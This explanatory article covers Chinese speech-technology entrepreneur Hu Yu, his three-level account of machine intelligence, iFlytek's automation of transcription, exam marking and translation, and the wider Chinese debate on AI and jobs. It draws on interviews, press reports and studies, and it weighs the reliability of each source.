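# Hu Yu on artificial intelligence, jobs and the future of work

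## Who is Hu Yu, and what did he think machines could and could not do?

Hu Yu (胡郁) is a Chinese speech scientist, entrepreneur and investor. He co-founded iFlytek (科大讯飞), which became known for software that speaks Chinese and recognises spoken Chinese. iFlytek now also builds its own large model (大模型), the usual Chinese term for systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data. Hu has since moved into chips and start-ups. In talks and interviews he sorts machine intelligence into three levels, and this scheme is his account of what people can do that machines cannot. In 2016 he held that machines had not reached the highest level.

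### From speech research to chips

Hu holds a doctorate in signal and information processing from the University of Science and Technology of China, according to *Dr. Yu HU, PhD*, his biography as an adjunct professor at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. iFlytek says it was founded in 1999 and listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2008. The founders did not initially think of themselves as working in AI. In an interview with Huawei's corporate magazine, Hu recalled that 1999 was a bad year for the field and joked that they might never have started the company had they known how tough a business AI would be. His team did not conclude until around 2004 that their work was a key part of AI.

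In November 2015, Hu was senior vice president of iFlytek and head of its research institute when he chaired a round table on what kind of intelligence future robots would need, according to the *2015世界机器人大会报道特刊* (2015), a special issue on that year's World Robot Conference. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, called him president in 2016. Huawei's magazine introduced him as executive president and president of the consumer business group in an undated interview. The interview is probably from mid-2018, because the latest event in it is from May 2018 and Huawei counted 13 straight iFlytek wins since 2005 in the Blizzard Challenge, a yearly speech-synthesis contest, which takes the count to 2017.

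When TechNode called Hu "president", it may have meant a turn as rotating president, or it may have shortened "executive president". iFlytek rotated its presidency from 2014 and went through two rounds in six years. But the chairman, Liu Qingfeng, kept the formal title of president until 8 February 2021, when Wu Xiaoru took it over, according to iFlytek's half-year report, *2021 年半年度报告* (2021). When the company explained the change, it did not name the executives who had taken turns.

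Hu left iFlytek in 2021, according to China AI Tech News' *AI technology innovation* (2021), an interview on an anonymous English-language blog and so a weak source for the date. iFlytek's half-year filing is consistent with that date but doesn't confirm it. It lists four people among the changes to the board and senior management in the first half of 2021, and Hu is not one of them. He probably left later in the year or no longer held such a post by January.

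His new company, Lingsi (聆思科技, also called ListenAI), designs chips that run AI inside a device rather than in a data centre. It came out of iFlytek's unit for connected devices in 2020. Hu chairs the company, a former iFlytek vice president runs it, and Liu invested more than RMB 100 million in it in 2021. According to ITBear's *讯飞系造芯，合肥国资近5亿重仓* (2026), Lingsi had shipped over 150 million chips by July 2026, to customers including the appliance makers Haier and Midea, and state funds from Anhui province and its capital, Hefei, had just led an investment round of nearly RMB 500 million. Lingsi plans to spend the money mainly on chips for what it calls cognitive large models, and to start selling the first of these chips by the end of 2026.

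Hu's stake in AI goes beyond Lingsi. HKUST credits him with incubating and investing in more than 40 technology companies, in fields from computer vision and AI processors to toy and service robots. He also held iFlytek shares. In December 2016 he and ten other shareholders gave Liu their voting, proposal and nomination rights for as long as they kept their stock. Hu's exact holding is unclear, but he was not among the ten largest shareholders at the end of June 2021, so he held no more than the tenth's 0.81%. At the RMB 150 billion market value that HKUST cites for the company, his shares could have been worth as much as about RMB 1.2 billion.

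Some of the products did work that people are paid to do. *讯飞智能录音笔*, a Peking University case study by 孟, 翁 and colleagues (2022), describes a voice recorder that iFlytek released in May 2019, which turns speech into text as the speaker talks. It came from the consumer business that Hu headed at the time of the Huawei interview. He therefore had a financial interest in the wide use of AI. It is not obvious which way this would bias his views, because someone who sells AI gains when customers believe machines are capable and loses if the public comes to fear them. Both his optimism about machines and his reassurances about people therefore warrant slight caution.

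### The three levels

Hu set out his scheme at a technology meetup in Shanghai in 2016, after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten the Korean master Lee Sedol. The match had revived talk of AI as a danger to humanity. Hu's message, as TechNode reported it, was that AI was developing quickly but had a long way to go before it compared with human intelligence. He went through the same levels with Huawei's magazine about two years later:

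- Computational intelligence is the ability to calculate and search. Go was his example on both occasions.
- Perceptual intelligence, which TechNode translated as "sensory intelligence", is the ability to hear, see and recognise. Speech recognition, iFlytek's old trade, belongs here. Huawei put the company's accuracy at over 98%, up from 60.2% six years earlier.
- Cognitive intelligence is the ability to understand language, hold knowledge, reason and decide. Here Hu's example was people, who can reason logically and take complex decisions because they have mastered language.

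He used these levels to make four points. Machines already beat people at calculation, and he told Huawei they had done so since they were invented. They also beat people at some kinds of sensing, since a computer can use radar, ultrasound or laser to sense its surroundings and people cannot. He argued that cognition separates humans from animals, and said in Shanghai, "No machine can do that now." Lastly, he argued that each machine was an expert in a single function. AlphaGo and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played board games, the robot Pepper provided company and entertainment, and none had a human's general range of abilities.

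The step about sensing is weaker than the one about calculation. Radar gives a machine a sense that people lack, but that does not mean the machine understands a busy street better than a pedestrian does. Hu's perceptual level is mostly about recognising what is sensed, which takes more than a sensor. This weakness matters less because the argument for human advantage rests almost entirely on cognition, where Hu limited his claim to "now".

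Since 2014 Hu had led the iFlytek Super Brain (讯飞超脑), a project whose stated aim was to move machines from perception to cognition. In Shanghai he said it combined neural networks for perception (viewing, reading and listening) with "thinking machines" for forming concepts and making decisions, and "expression machines" for carrying the decisions out. TechNode distinguished two ways to build such a system. One was to copy the organisation of the human brain with the help of neuroscience, and the other was to train artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, which the technology industry found more accessible. Super Brain took the second approach, as did Google Brain and Baidu Brain, although Huawei also mentioned some brain-inspired research at iFlytek.

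The data came partly from customers, so iFlytek's research plan depended on mass adoption as much as its sales plan did. Hu compared the process to ripples. As a product reaches more people, their use of it produces more data, the system updates itself on that data, and his team can improve the product faster. By the time of the Huawei interview, 860,000 developers had worked on iFlytek's voice platform. TechNode had reported 180,000 for iFlytek's AI platform in 2016.

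Hu's claim that machines lacked cognition was thus both a description of the field and an argument for his own project, though many researchers with nothing to sell would have agreed with him in 2016. In 2018 Huawei's interviewer gave his view as being that AI was "starting to approach human intelligence", which is clearly more optimistic than his earlier "a long way to go", even allowing for the enthusiasm of a partner company's magazine. In the 2021 blog interview, Hu said that publicity for pure concepts had peaked in 2016 and 2017.

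### What this implied for work

Neither TechNode's report of the Shanghai talk nor the Huawei interview contains a forecast about jobs. What follows is an inference from Hu's argument.

Displacement means that a machine does work a person was paid to do, and the job or the hiring for it shrinks. Augmentation means that a machine does part of a job while the person keeps the job and does more or better work.

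If machines are ahead of people in calculation and some sensing but behind in language and reasoning, and each machine is good for only one function, then they should augment most jobs, because a job is usually a bundle of tasks. A court clerk listens, types, notices when a witness contradicts herself, and knows what to ask the judge about. A speech recogniser of 2016 could take over the typing and leave the rest to the clerk. On this view, white-collar work, meaning office and professional work done mainly with language, numbers and judgement, would be about the safest kind, except for its numerical tasks.

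Hu's inference is shaky even if every premise is true. Some jobs consist almost entirely of one function, so a single-function machine can replace a typist who transcribes recordings all day. Augmentation can also lead to displacement, even if the machine understands none of the words it processes. Suppose a minute-taker spends half her hours typing up notes and a recorder now does this for her. She can cover twice as many meetings, so unless the firm holds more meetings, it needs half as many minute-takers. It can reach that number without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave.

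The argument that people are safe because no machine can reason "now" holds only until one can, and Hu was spending iFlytek's research budget to make that happen sooner.

### What became of the claim about cognition

The claim was fair in 2016 but no longer holds. CAREC Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), a slide presentation on the state of the field, dates machines passing people at Go to 2016 and on SQuAD 2.0 to 2019, followed by ChatGPT in 2022. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which a program answers questions about short passages and has to notice when a passage holds no answer. High scores on it were the first evidence against the idea that only people could handle language, but the evidence was weak because a program could do well on the test and be useless for anything else. ChatGPT did more to undermine the argument about single functions, because the same system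 drafted letters, explained tax rules and wrote computer code without having been built for any one of these tasks.

Hu gave his own response a year later, in an interview in Guiyang on 10 November 2023, on the eve of a forum about the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming and the spirit of enterprise (王, 2023, *专访科大讯飞联合创始人胡郁*). He said large models had brought "a major change". As a modest example, he suggested that one could build an expert system on Wang Yangming's thought and the stories around it, and spread it abroad in many languages. He also spoke of a new round of change in how people live and produce, and concluded that scientists and entrepreneurs should work closely together, but he said nothing about workers.

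Hu kept the three levels as they were in 2016 but changed where he placed the machines. In the same interview he said iFlytek had moved from perceptual to cognitive intelligence, with applications in education, city management and healthcare. The Chinese verb he used, 迈向, means to stride towards something, so it is not quite clear whether he thought the company had reached cognitive intelligence. His earlier claim was only about what was true "now", so strictly speaking he had nothing to retract.

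By the summer of 2025 it was much harder to doubt that machines could reason. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, earning a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Both systems were versions of general language models, the kind that people also use for code and correspondence, so the point about single functions no longer holds either.

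One could still defend Hu by pointing to the rest of his definition. In Shanghai he spoke of understanding "through thought, experience and senses", and solving an Olympiad problem does not establish that a model has experiences. But employers pay for the contract, the diagnosis or the program and seldom ask what it was like to produce it, so this defence saves very little of the part of his view that mattered for work.

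Hu's order of the levels has held up less well than his caution about "now". He presented perception as something machines had already achieved and cognition as the highest level. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, gave four leading models of that year visual tasks that people find trivial, such as counting how often two lines cross or telling whether two circles overlap, and the models often got them wrong. The same models could already write serviceable essays and computer code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines master perception before cognition.

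Hu was right, however, about the importance of language. He insisted in 2016 that AI was impossible without a grasp of human language, the concepts behind it and the relations between them, and machines did become general by training on language. His 2016 premises implied that clerks, translators and analysts were sheltered because their jobs consist of language and reasoning. If we keep his scheme and update only the facts about machines, those jobs become the most exposed.

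## Has Hu Yu said which jobs AI will take, and how soon?

Hu has not named any job that AI will take, or given a date for it, in any known speech, interview or social-media post.

Hu's public remarks as an executive were mostly about companies and customers. In October 2017, when iFlytek announced a fund of 1.02 billion yuan (about $150 million) for software and hardware developers, China Daily Africa's *Quotable* (2017) quoted him as saying that the company knew "how to help traditional companies upgrade themselves through AI". The remark is equally consistent with AI helping workers and replacing them. Two years later, *China's AI industry creating real benefits* (Cheng, 2019) reported that Hu, after iFlytek launched a smart recorder in Beijing, said AI would "create real value for consumers" that year. In the 2021 interview that China AI Tech News reposted, he said people were increasingly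 discussing how AI affects "our life and business", but his point was that firms had found practical uses for it.

Hu's colleagues at iFlytek made forecasts that could easily be mistaken for his. Reporting on an interview with Zhang Wuxu, then the company's general manager of international development, gov.cn (2017) gave the company's view that AI would change people's jobs in the coming decade. In *Job prospects in the age of AI may be less severe*, Chu (2019) reported that Du Lan, a senior vice president, said the effect on jobs might be milder than people thought. In October 2026, about five years after Hu left the company, its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told 李 (2026), in *暂不必担忧模型的失控*, that within five to ten years 10% to 20% of people might be enough to produce everything society needs.

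There is more evidence about the tasks that iFlytek automated while Hu was one of its executives, but it does not show what Hu expected. Most of the figures come from the interview in Huawei's magazine, and Huawei had a commercial interest in making iFlytek look good. It had built iFlytek's speech technology into its phones, and in May 2018 the two companies signed an agreement covering cloud services, infrastructure, smart devices and office systems. The article names no independent evaluator for any of the figures.

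### Court reporters and stenographers

In a court pilot, trials were 30% shorter when speech recognition did the work of a human reporter, according to Huawei. The article does not explain why, but the likely reason is that nobody had to pause while a typist caught up. It also leaves out how many trials the pilot covered, how accurate the transcripts were and whether the courts employed fewer people afterwards.

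As with the minute-taker and her recorder, the courts would need fewer staff only if they did not use the saved time to hear more cases. Somebody would still have to correct the transcript and get the parties to sign it. But this is the iFlytek case closest to displacement, because the software took over the central task of a job.

Some of the people who did this kind of work were already worried. Zhang (2018), in *For shorthand typists, AI brings end to boom times*, spoke to Chinese stenographers that spring. Courts were a major source of work for them, and iFlytek had just unveiled a system that would record hearings and help judges review cases of homicide, theft, telecom fraud and illegal fundraising. Li Zhengjie, one of the stenographers, had been thinking about the problem since 2010. He mainly blamed speech-recognition software for journalists' dwindling demand for transcripts, and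 he admitted that in a quiet room with clear speakers the software was faster and better than people.

Li still expected conference stenographers to keep their work, at least in the short term. He argued that only a person could tell who was speaking when, and that conference halls were usually too noisy for the software. A colleague named Ma agreed about the noise, since most of the interviews she transcribed took place in streets or restaurants. Li thought stenography would coexist with AI, as radio had with television.

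Li's account of the journalists is more reliable than his forecast. As a stenographer he knew whether orders were coming in, but his living depended on the comparison with radio being right. Both of his reasons were also engineering problems that companies were trying to solve. According to 孟, 翁 and colleagues, iFlytek's smart recorder, which came out thirteen months after Zhang's article, had noise reduction and sound-source localisation, which works out the direction a voice comes from and so helps to separate speakers. These features were aimed at the weaknesses Li was relying on, though they do not prove that the recorder could cope with a crowded restaurant.

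### Exam marking

In a test in Jiangsu province, two AI systems marked a series of college entrance papers. Their marks on the Chinese essays differed by less than seven points a paper on average. Huawei called the marks "92.82 percent consistent", more than 5 percent above the average for two teachers, which puts the teachers at roughly 88% or a little lower. A trial in Hunan province gave similar scores.

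The 92.82% figure measures agreement between two machines. Agreement matters in an exam because a pupil's mark should not depend on who reads the essay, but both markers could be wrong in the same way. If both systems overvalued long essays full of stock phrases, they would agree closely while rewarding the wrong pupils. A more convincing test would compare each system's marks with marks that experienced examiners had agreed on after discussion, but the article reports no such comparison. It also doesn't define "consistent" or give the maximum mark, so it is hard to judge whether seven points is a large gap.

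Even if machines did mark better than teachers, marking would still be a small part of a teacher's job. Most entrance exam markers are teachers who do it for a short time each summer and then go back to their classes. If a machine took over, they would lose some extra pay but avoid a lot of tedious work.

There is little recent evidence on everyday marking, and none of it points to job losses. Liu said in *科大讯飞刘庆峰* (People's Daily, 2026) that AI can mark homework and analyse mistakes to help teachers see how their pupils are doing, provided that the explanations are accurate, the content is suitable and pupils' data is safe. His company sells such products to schools, so it has an interest in describing them this way. Yang Zheng, a 29-year-old chemistry teacher with less of a stake, told the Associated Press that he did not see AI as a threat to his job and was glad that pupils could ask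 it follow-up questions when no teacher was around (Chan and Fu, 2026, *Workers in China worry over being replaced*). However, he is only one teacher, and he was talking about help with homework, not marking.

The gap between a task and a job also shows up inside companies. By October 2026 iFlytek was selling "digital employees", AI agents meant to fill professional roles, including one for bank-card call centres. At the forum where the company launched its platform for them, its president, Wu Xiaoru, said that AI had clearly made individuals more efficient but that organisations had not yet seen the full benefit, as 赵 (2026) reported in *科大讯飞企业数智化转型论坛聚焦数字员工落地*. Wu blamed clumsy workflows between departments and companies' failure to record what they know. This was partly a sales pitch, since the new platform is supposed to fix such problems, but the admission deserves some weight because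 someone selling digital employees has little reason to understate what AI has already saved. A firm that saves an hour of each person's day cannot cut a post until it has rearranged the remaining work.

### Translators and interpreters

iFlytek released its handheld translator in 2016 and a second version in April 2018. The newer device interpreted in real time between Mandarin and 33 other languages and Chinese dialects, and it could translate text in photographs. Huawei gave no figure for the accuracy of the translations. It did report that 86% of users took the device on holiday. Very few tourists would otherwise have hired an interpreter to order dinner, so most of this use was probably new and took work from nobody.

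Hu's own comments on the translator were about its design, and he said nothing about interpreters. He disagreed with people who thought a phone app would do, because background noise interferes with phones, apps take more than one click, and it is not always polite to stick a phone in someone's face.

He came closer to the subject in September 2018, during a public dispute over a conference in Shanghai. A Japanese professor gave a speech in English while a screen displayed streams of text in English and Chinese. Shen writes in *iFlytek accused of using humans to power its AI translator* that both streams carried the name of an iFlytek product. Bell Wang, one of the interpreters at the event, accused the company of passing off his team's work as the machine's.

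Wang's best evidence was a transcription error, recounted in Sixth Tone's *AI Company Accused of Using Humans to Fake Its AI* (2018). The English stream turned "Davos Forum" into "Devil's Forum", but the Chinese stream had the name right, just as Wang's partner had interpreted it. If the software had translated its own English transcript, the mistake would probably have carried over into Chinese. The simpler explanation is that the software transcribed what the interpreters said in Chinese.

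iFlytek did not really dispute this. Hu wrote on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that the tool at the conference was for transcription and not for translation. Caixin Global's *iFlytek Accused of Giving Its AI Program Credit for Translations* (2018) also quoted a Weibo post in which iFlytek's CEO denied misleading anyone and insisted that everyone knew the two services were completely different. That was probably Hu, whom Sixth Tone called the CEO, but Caixin Global did not name the writer and dated the post a day later.

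His defence describes the software accurately, but it is weak on what the screen showed, because most of the audience will assume that the company's machine translated an English speech if the company's name appears above the Chinese version. The defence also covers only what one product did on one day, so it doesn't imply any view about the future of interpreters.

The remark that does sound like such a view came from Liu, who said earlier that week that "currently machines still cannot replace interpreters" and that the future lay in combining people and machines. iFlytek pointed reporters to these remarks after the accusation, so they appear next to Hu's post in Sixth Tone's report, and a hasty reader could easily attribute them to Hu. TechNode's *iFlytek Accused of Giving Its AI Program Credit for Translations* (2018) gives the company's phrase for the arrangement as "human-machine coupling".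 Shanghai International Studies University held a dialogue on AI with iFlytek in November and used the same phrase in the title of its account, *SISU-iFLYTEK Cooperation*.

Coupling described AI as augmenting human workers, and in 2018 that was largely accurate. A sales representative told Caixin Global that the machines could translate English into Chinese but that Chinese into English still relied on people. iFlytek charged about 20,000 yuan ($2,900) for half a day of the Chinese-to-English service. After Wang's letter, other interpreters said they had received offers to work on iFlytek's behalf, so for a while the company was a source of work for human interpreters. But iFlytek was not entirely consistent. Dai (2018) reported in *National AI champion iFlytek in dispute over ‘automated’ speech translation* that the company also maintained it had the technology for simultaneous translation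 without human interpreters.

Six weeks after the row, Hu announced that iFlytek had won its ninth top prize of the year in international translation competitions, according to China Daily's *iFlytek leads the world in AI translation* (2018). The latest was for translating speech between English and German with an end-to-end model, which turns speech in one language into text in another without first transcribing it. Such competitions compare systems with one another, so winning one does not establish that a system is as good as an interpreter. Most Chinese interpreters also do not depend on work between English and German.

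Wang wrote that AI might one day understand language and take interpreters' jobs, "but it's definitely not now". In April 2025, China Daily's *AI impact to change future workforce* (2025) reported that large language models "excel in simultaneous translation" and that people expected the new models to replace a growing number of jobs. The language professions were adjusting too. In May 2025, iFlytek exhibited its translation products at a forum for translators and interpreters in Hong Kong, according to iFLYTEK (2025). Tongji University (2026) reported that staff from its School of Foreign Studies visited the company's Shanghai office in April 2026 to discuss what the language industry needs and how to train students for it.

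The most direct evidence of harm comes from Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, who told Chan and Fu in August 2026 that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half from years earlier. Du had been helping to train an AI model to translate, which brought in more work, at least for the time being. Chan and Fu added that foreign-language degrees, once popular, had increasingly fallen out of favour as AI translation tools spread.

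This is one translator's estimate, not a wage survey, and students may have other reasons for avoiding languages. It also doesn't cover conference interpreters, who may have fared better. But it fits what one would expect when a machine produces a usable draft and the customer pays a person only to correct it. The translator still has a job, so a count of jobs would not show the harm. Of the three kinds of work that iFlytek automated in Hu's time, translation has the strongest later evidence of harm to workers, although the company said in 2018 that people and machines would work together.

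### How the press presented Hu

Journalists rarely pressed Hu to talk about employment. TechNode opened its report of his 2016 talk with fears of catastrophe, mentioning Bill Gates and Elon Musk and quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It then presented Hu as an industry insider who offered reassurance about extinction but not about jobs.

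China Daily usually quoted him on company news, such as a fund, a prize or a new recorder. Cheng introduced him as "rotating president" in 2019, so it is fairly clear that he took a turn in that post.

The Guiyang interview of November 2023 is the most striking case, because jobs did not come up even though ChatGPT had been released about a year earlier. 王倩, a reporter for the local news site Guiyang Net, conducted the interview, and the national outlet Huanqiu carried it. Guiyang promotes itself through the philosopher Wang Yangming, and the conversation centred on his idea of the unity of knowledge and action (知行合一). Hu applied the idea to iFlytek, where he saw research as one path and turning research into products as another. He advised Guiyang to use big data in language teaching, to bring Wang's thought into lessons and to link it with tourism. 王 called Hu an outstanding scientist and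 entrepreneur and listed his honours.

Only the interpreting row drew a large public reaction, and it went viral in China, according to Dai. People were angry about who deserved credit for the Chinese text on a screen, though Sixth Tone began its report with the common fear that AI will steal people's jobs and joked that here people might be taking work from AI. There is no sign that anyone in China has criticised or praised Hu for a remark about jobs.

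## How does Hu Yu's position compare with China's debate on office jobs since ChatGPT?

Hu has no recorded position in the debate about office jobs that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although it concerns the work he said machines could not do in 2016. Other well-known people in Chinese technology and media have given views ranging from reassurance that creative staff will be the last to lose their jobs to a forecast that a tenth to a fifth of people may soon be enough for all the production society needs.

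### From the factory to the office

In 2019 iFlytek's Du Lan told Chu that "the AI of today" could do only jobs "that are well defined with boundaries". She expected machines to handle simple, repetitive tasks and people to do the more creative ones. In the first half of 2023, small Chinese firms found that AI could also do a fair amount of the creative work.

The podcast StoryFM collected four accounts from those months, published in English in The China Story's *How AI Changed the Way We Work*. Zhu Bolong runs a company of about 20 people that makes dance games. In February 2023 he told all his staff to try AI tools, even if they had to put their regular tasks aside. He soon found that a colleague in operations could make posters and backgrounds without the company's designer, so he called the designer into the stairwell and told him to change jobs or leave. The designer left and found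 no work for several months. Zhu admitted that the salary saved was small, but it paid for a subscription to the image generator Midjourney.

That subscription largely explains why the worry moved. A factory that wants to replace people has to buy robots, install them and rearrange the production line, while Zhu needed a few weeks of practice and one designer's wages. His programmers, at first dismissive, came to think that ChatGPT could replace at least 30% of their workload. A Li, a musician in Xi'an, went from about a dozen orders a month for custom songs and soundtracks to none, because AI had cut the price from thousands of yuan to hundreds.

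Zhu later decided that he needed a full-time designer after all, to supervise the computer. Nearly 150 people applied within a week, and one lowered the salary he was asking for from 12,000 yuan a month to 8,000. Zhu was looking for people at "D level" who could do "A-level work" with AI's help, because they cost less. As in translation, AI may reduce pay rather than the number of jobs.

The account of Xiao A, a 24-year-old game artist in Xiamen, is more worrying in one respect, because the boss dismissed a few people even though Xiao A found that AI had barely reduced the team's workload. Somebody still had to correct its drawings and remove the traces of AI that gamers dislike. The remaining staff worked until 10:30 at night for more than 20 days in a row. An employer's belief that AI can do a job may be enough for someone to lose that job, at least until the employer finds out otherwise.

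Four stories chosen for a podcast cannot show how common any of this was, and one of the four speakers was earning good money by teaching designers to use the new tools. Manual work was not safe either. JD.com's founder said in November 2025 that robots had replaced 90% of the former workforce at a new sorting centre in Beijing (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Chinese tech leaders spotlight AI future at World Internet Conference*).

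### How many jobs, and how soon?

| Speaker | Date | Share of jobs | Time frame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, investor | 2017 | About 50% | Ten years | In 2026: advice on which kinds of work to choose |
| Du Lan, iFlytek | August 2019 | No figure; milder than feared | None | People and machines share the work; new jobs appear |
| Gong Yu, iQiyi | May 2023 | No figure; creative staff go last | None | Learn to use the tools |
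| Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek | Early 2025 | No figure | None | AI unemployment insurance, early warning, free training |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek | November 2025 | "Many" | One or two decades | Technology firms warn the public which jobs are at risk |
| Hu Xijin, commentator | October 2026 | Rejects the idea that most will go | None | Protected sectors, more tax from AI firms, learning AI |
| Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek | October 2026 | 10–20% of people may suffice for production | Five to ten years | Safety net, shorter hours, new kinds of paid activity |

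Lee, who chairs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, was warning people well before ChatGPT. Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, reported that Lee still called his forecast "uncannily accurate" in March 2024 because, he said, everybody had come to agree with him about the pace once generative AI arrived. That is evidence about opinion, but not much evidence about jobs. With 2027 almost here and China's urban unemployment rate at about 5%, the forecast is hard to defend unless "replace" means only that AI could do the work. Lee's other claim, that white-collar jobs would go faster than blue-collar ones, fits the 2023 accounts better.

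Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Lee was recommending that people turn instead to fields with little data, open-ended work such as plumbing or repairing air conditioners, physical labour, and above all work that depends on human trust, such as nursing and teaching. This advice is sensible for one person but would work less well for a whole country, because plumbers' wages would fall if millions of office workers took up plumbing.

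Lee also said that AI lacks a "right brain", meaning intuitive and creative thinking. Two months later OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, some on problems that had been unsolved for decades. Mathematics is a closed field in Lee's sense, since a proof is either right or wrong, so the manuscripts weaken his claim about creativity more than his distinction between open and closed work.

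Gong Yu, the head of the video site iQiyi, told its annual conference that AI would replace people who create films and television shows last because they have the highest level of human intelligence, according to Zhang (2023), in *AI Is Just a Tool, Not a Threat to Jobs*. Like Hu with his three levels, Gong ranked abilities and assumed that machines would master the most impressive ones last. He spoke in front of a screen of Midjourney images, and his company was already using AI to help develop story outlines.

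Later evidence counts against him, though it comes from cheaper kinds of production than iQiyi's long series. Chan and Fu cite Chinese media reports that the number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, as producers turned to AI. They also spoke to Wang Zhicheng, who wrote scripts for children's educational videos. He found AI scripts repetitive and formulaic, but the parent company still laid off roughly half of its 13 scriptwriters. Wang then resigned and started his own studio.

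Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said that technology companies should act as "guardians of humanity", though he remained optimistic that other jobs would appear. His remedy relies on companies publicising the harm their own products may do. They have little incentive to do this thoroughly, and a warning doesn't help a worker who can't find another job.

In *胡锡进：AI很快取代大部分工作岗位？* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, responded to talk in chat groups and at dinner tables over the National Day holiday. He wrote that AI would never replace the great majority of jobs because "we" would never allow it. He said new work had to appear as fast as AI removed the old, and some sectors had to serve as protected zones or buffers. He was describing what society should permit more than forecasting what will happen. A protected firm that keeps clerks it no longer needs will have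 higher costs than its competitors. Hu Xijin's proposal that AI companies pay more tax when they out-compete human labour could cover part of those costs.

### The range within iFlytek

Du's 2019 optimism depended partly on new occupations such as data annotators, who label the examples from which AI learns. China did create such jobs, but relying on them is risky because the work may last only until the model is good enough. The Chengdu translator who was helping to train a translation model faced this risk.

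Liu was already calling for protection against job losses in early 2025. Sun reported in *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* that Liu had proposed a pilot insurance scheme, led by the government and run by commercial insurers, with a dedicated fund for the most vulnerable jobs. Liu also wanted an early-warning system in the manufacturing regions around the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Companies that used AI on a large scale would have to report how many jobs they had displaced and how they planned to re-employ people. This reporting requirement is stronger than Chen's idea because it would produce figures that outsiders could check.

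In March 2026 Liu proposed changes to education at every level and help for "one-person companies", in which one person uses AI to do the work of a whole firm. The help included simpler registration, suitable taxes, finance, and subsidies for computing power and software (中国证券报, 2026). Six months later, according to *刘庆峰对话清北学子* (张, 2026), he told students at Tsinghua and Peking universities that 99.9% of attempts by one person to run finance, research, sales and management with a large model would fail. He was recruiting for iFlytek at the time, so he had a reason to steer them towards a salaried job. Still, if he was even roughly right, one-person companies will not absorb many displaced workers.

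Liu's October 2026 forecast, in the interview with 李, went much further than anything in the 2025 proposal. He based it on the speed of recent progress, especially in combining software with hardware. He thought training methods had seen no great breakthrough in the past year, and that models had improved because they were larger and had more good data. His forecast therefore did not depend on a new invention, only on further improvement of the same kind. He called AI's effect on work a more urgent problem than whether it might become self-aware or escape control.

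Liu wanted a basic safety net first. He then asked whether the working week could shrink from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, so that more people could keep a job and a sense of achievement. He also suggested that society might one day pay people to exercise or to sing well.

Whether the proposal adds up depends on what Liu meant by 10% to 20% of people. Three four-hour days make a 12-hour week, which is 30% of the present 40 hours. If he meant 10% to 20% of today's workers, a 12-hour week for everyone would still supply more labour than production needs. If he meant 10% to 20% of the whole population, the proposal fits better, because only about half of Chinese people have jobs and production would then need roughly 20% to 40% of today's workers. In either case someone would have to pay for the singing, and Liu did not say who.

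### From what AI can do to who has a job

Even if Liu is right about the technology, 80% of people won't necessarily be out of work. He was talking about producing the goods that people need for work and daily life. In rich countries, a few percent of workers already grow the food, and most of the rest work in other jobs. But the move out of farming took generations, and Liu expects this change within ten years.

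He also told the students that large models could do 95% to 99% of the basic work, but that highly skilled people had to check the crucial last 1%, because a hidden fault in medicine, energy or aerospace could be disastrous. That last 1% of the tasks may take far more than 1% of the time. If checking a contract takes a third as long as drafting it, a law firm with the same amount of business still needs a third of its lawyers. Liu's forecast can therefore come true only if checking becomes very quick or customers accept unchecked work.

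Employers also have to adopt the technology and reorganise around it. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a research review by 李力行 and 王安琪 (2026), concludes that AI's effect on inequality depends on actual adoption, on which tasks it replaces or augments, on workers' skills, and on how firms and institutions respond. Adoption is unlikely to delay AI's effects for long in China. The market researcher IDC, which Chan and Fu cite, found that the share of industrial companies saying they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Companies can say they use AI without having reorganised around it, so the 2025 figure probably overstates how much work had changed.

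The effect of AI on employment also depends on demand. If AI makes a product cheaper and customers buy much more of it, the firm may need more people even though each unit takes less labour. *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳*, a 2024 study of Chinese listed companies, found that firms using AI employed more people, but only where demand responded strongly to price and the technology was capable and suited to the firm. Employment fell at firms in the same industry that did not use AI. Some jobs may therefore have shifted from these firms to the adopters, so the result does not show a gain for workers as a whole.

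Economist Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is less hopeful than Du about new jobs. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), he warned that they may be fewer than the jobs lost and may come later. Even the delay could do serious harm, because a programmer with a mortgage cannot wait five years for a new occupation to appear. Cai wants law and policy to steer developers away from aiming to replace workers. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he also recommends reforming welfare and the household registration system, which ties many public services to a person's registered home.

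### Layoffs and the official figures

Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. He had doubted that AI could do the work perfectly, but his bosses thought it was close enough. Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI.

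The cuts had other possible causes besides AI. Growth was already slowing, the housing slump had reduced household wealth, and consumers were spending less because they feared for their jobs. A company in trouble may also prefer to blame AI. Fei's story is good evidence that managers had AI in mind when they made cuts, but it doesn't show how many of the 160 would have kept their jobs without AI.

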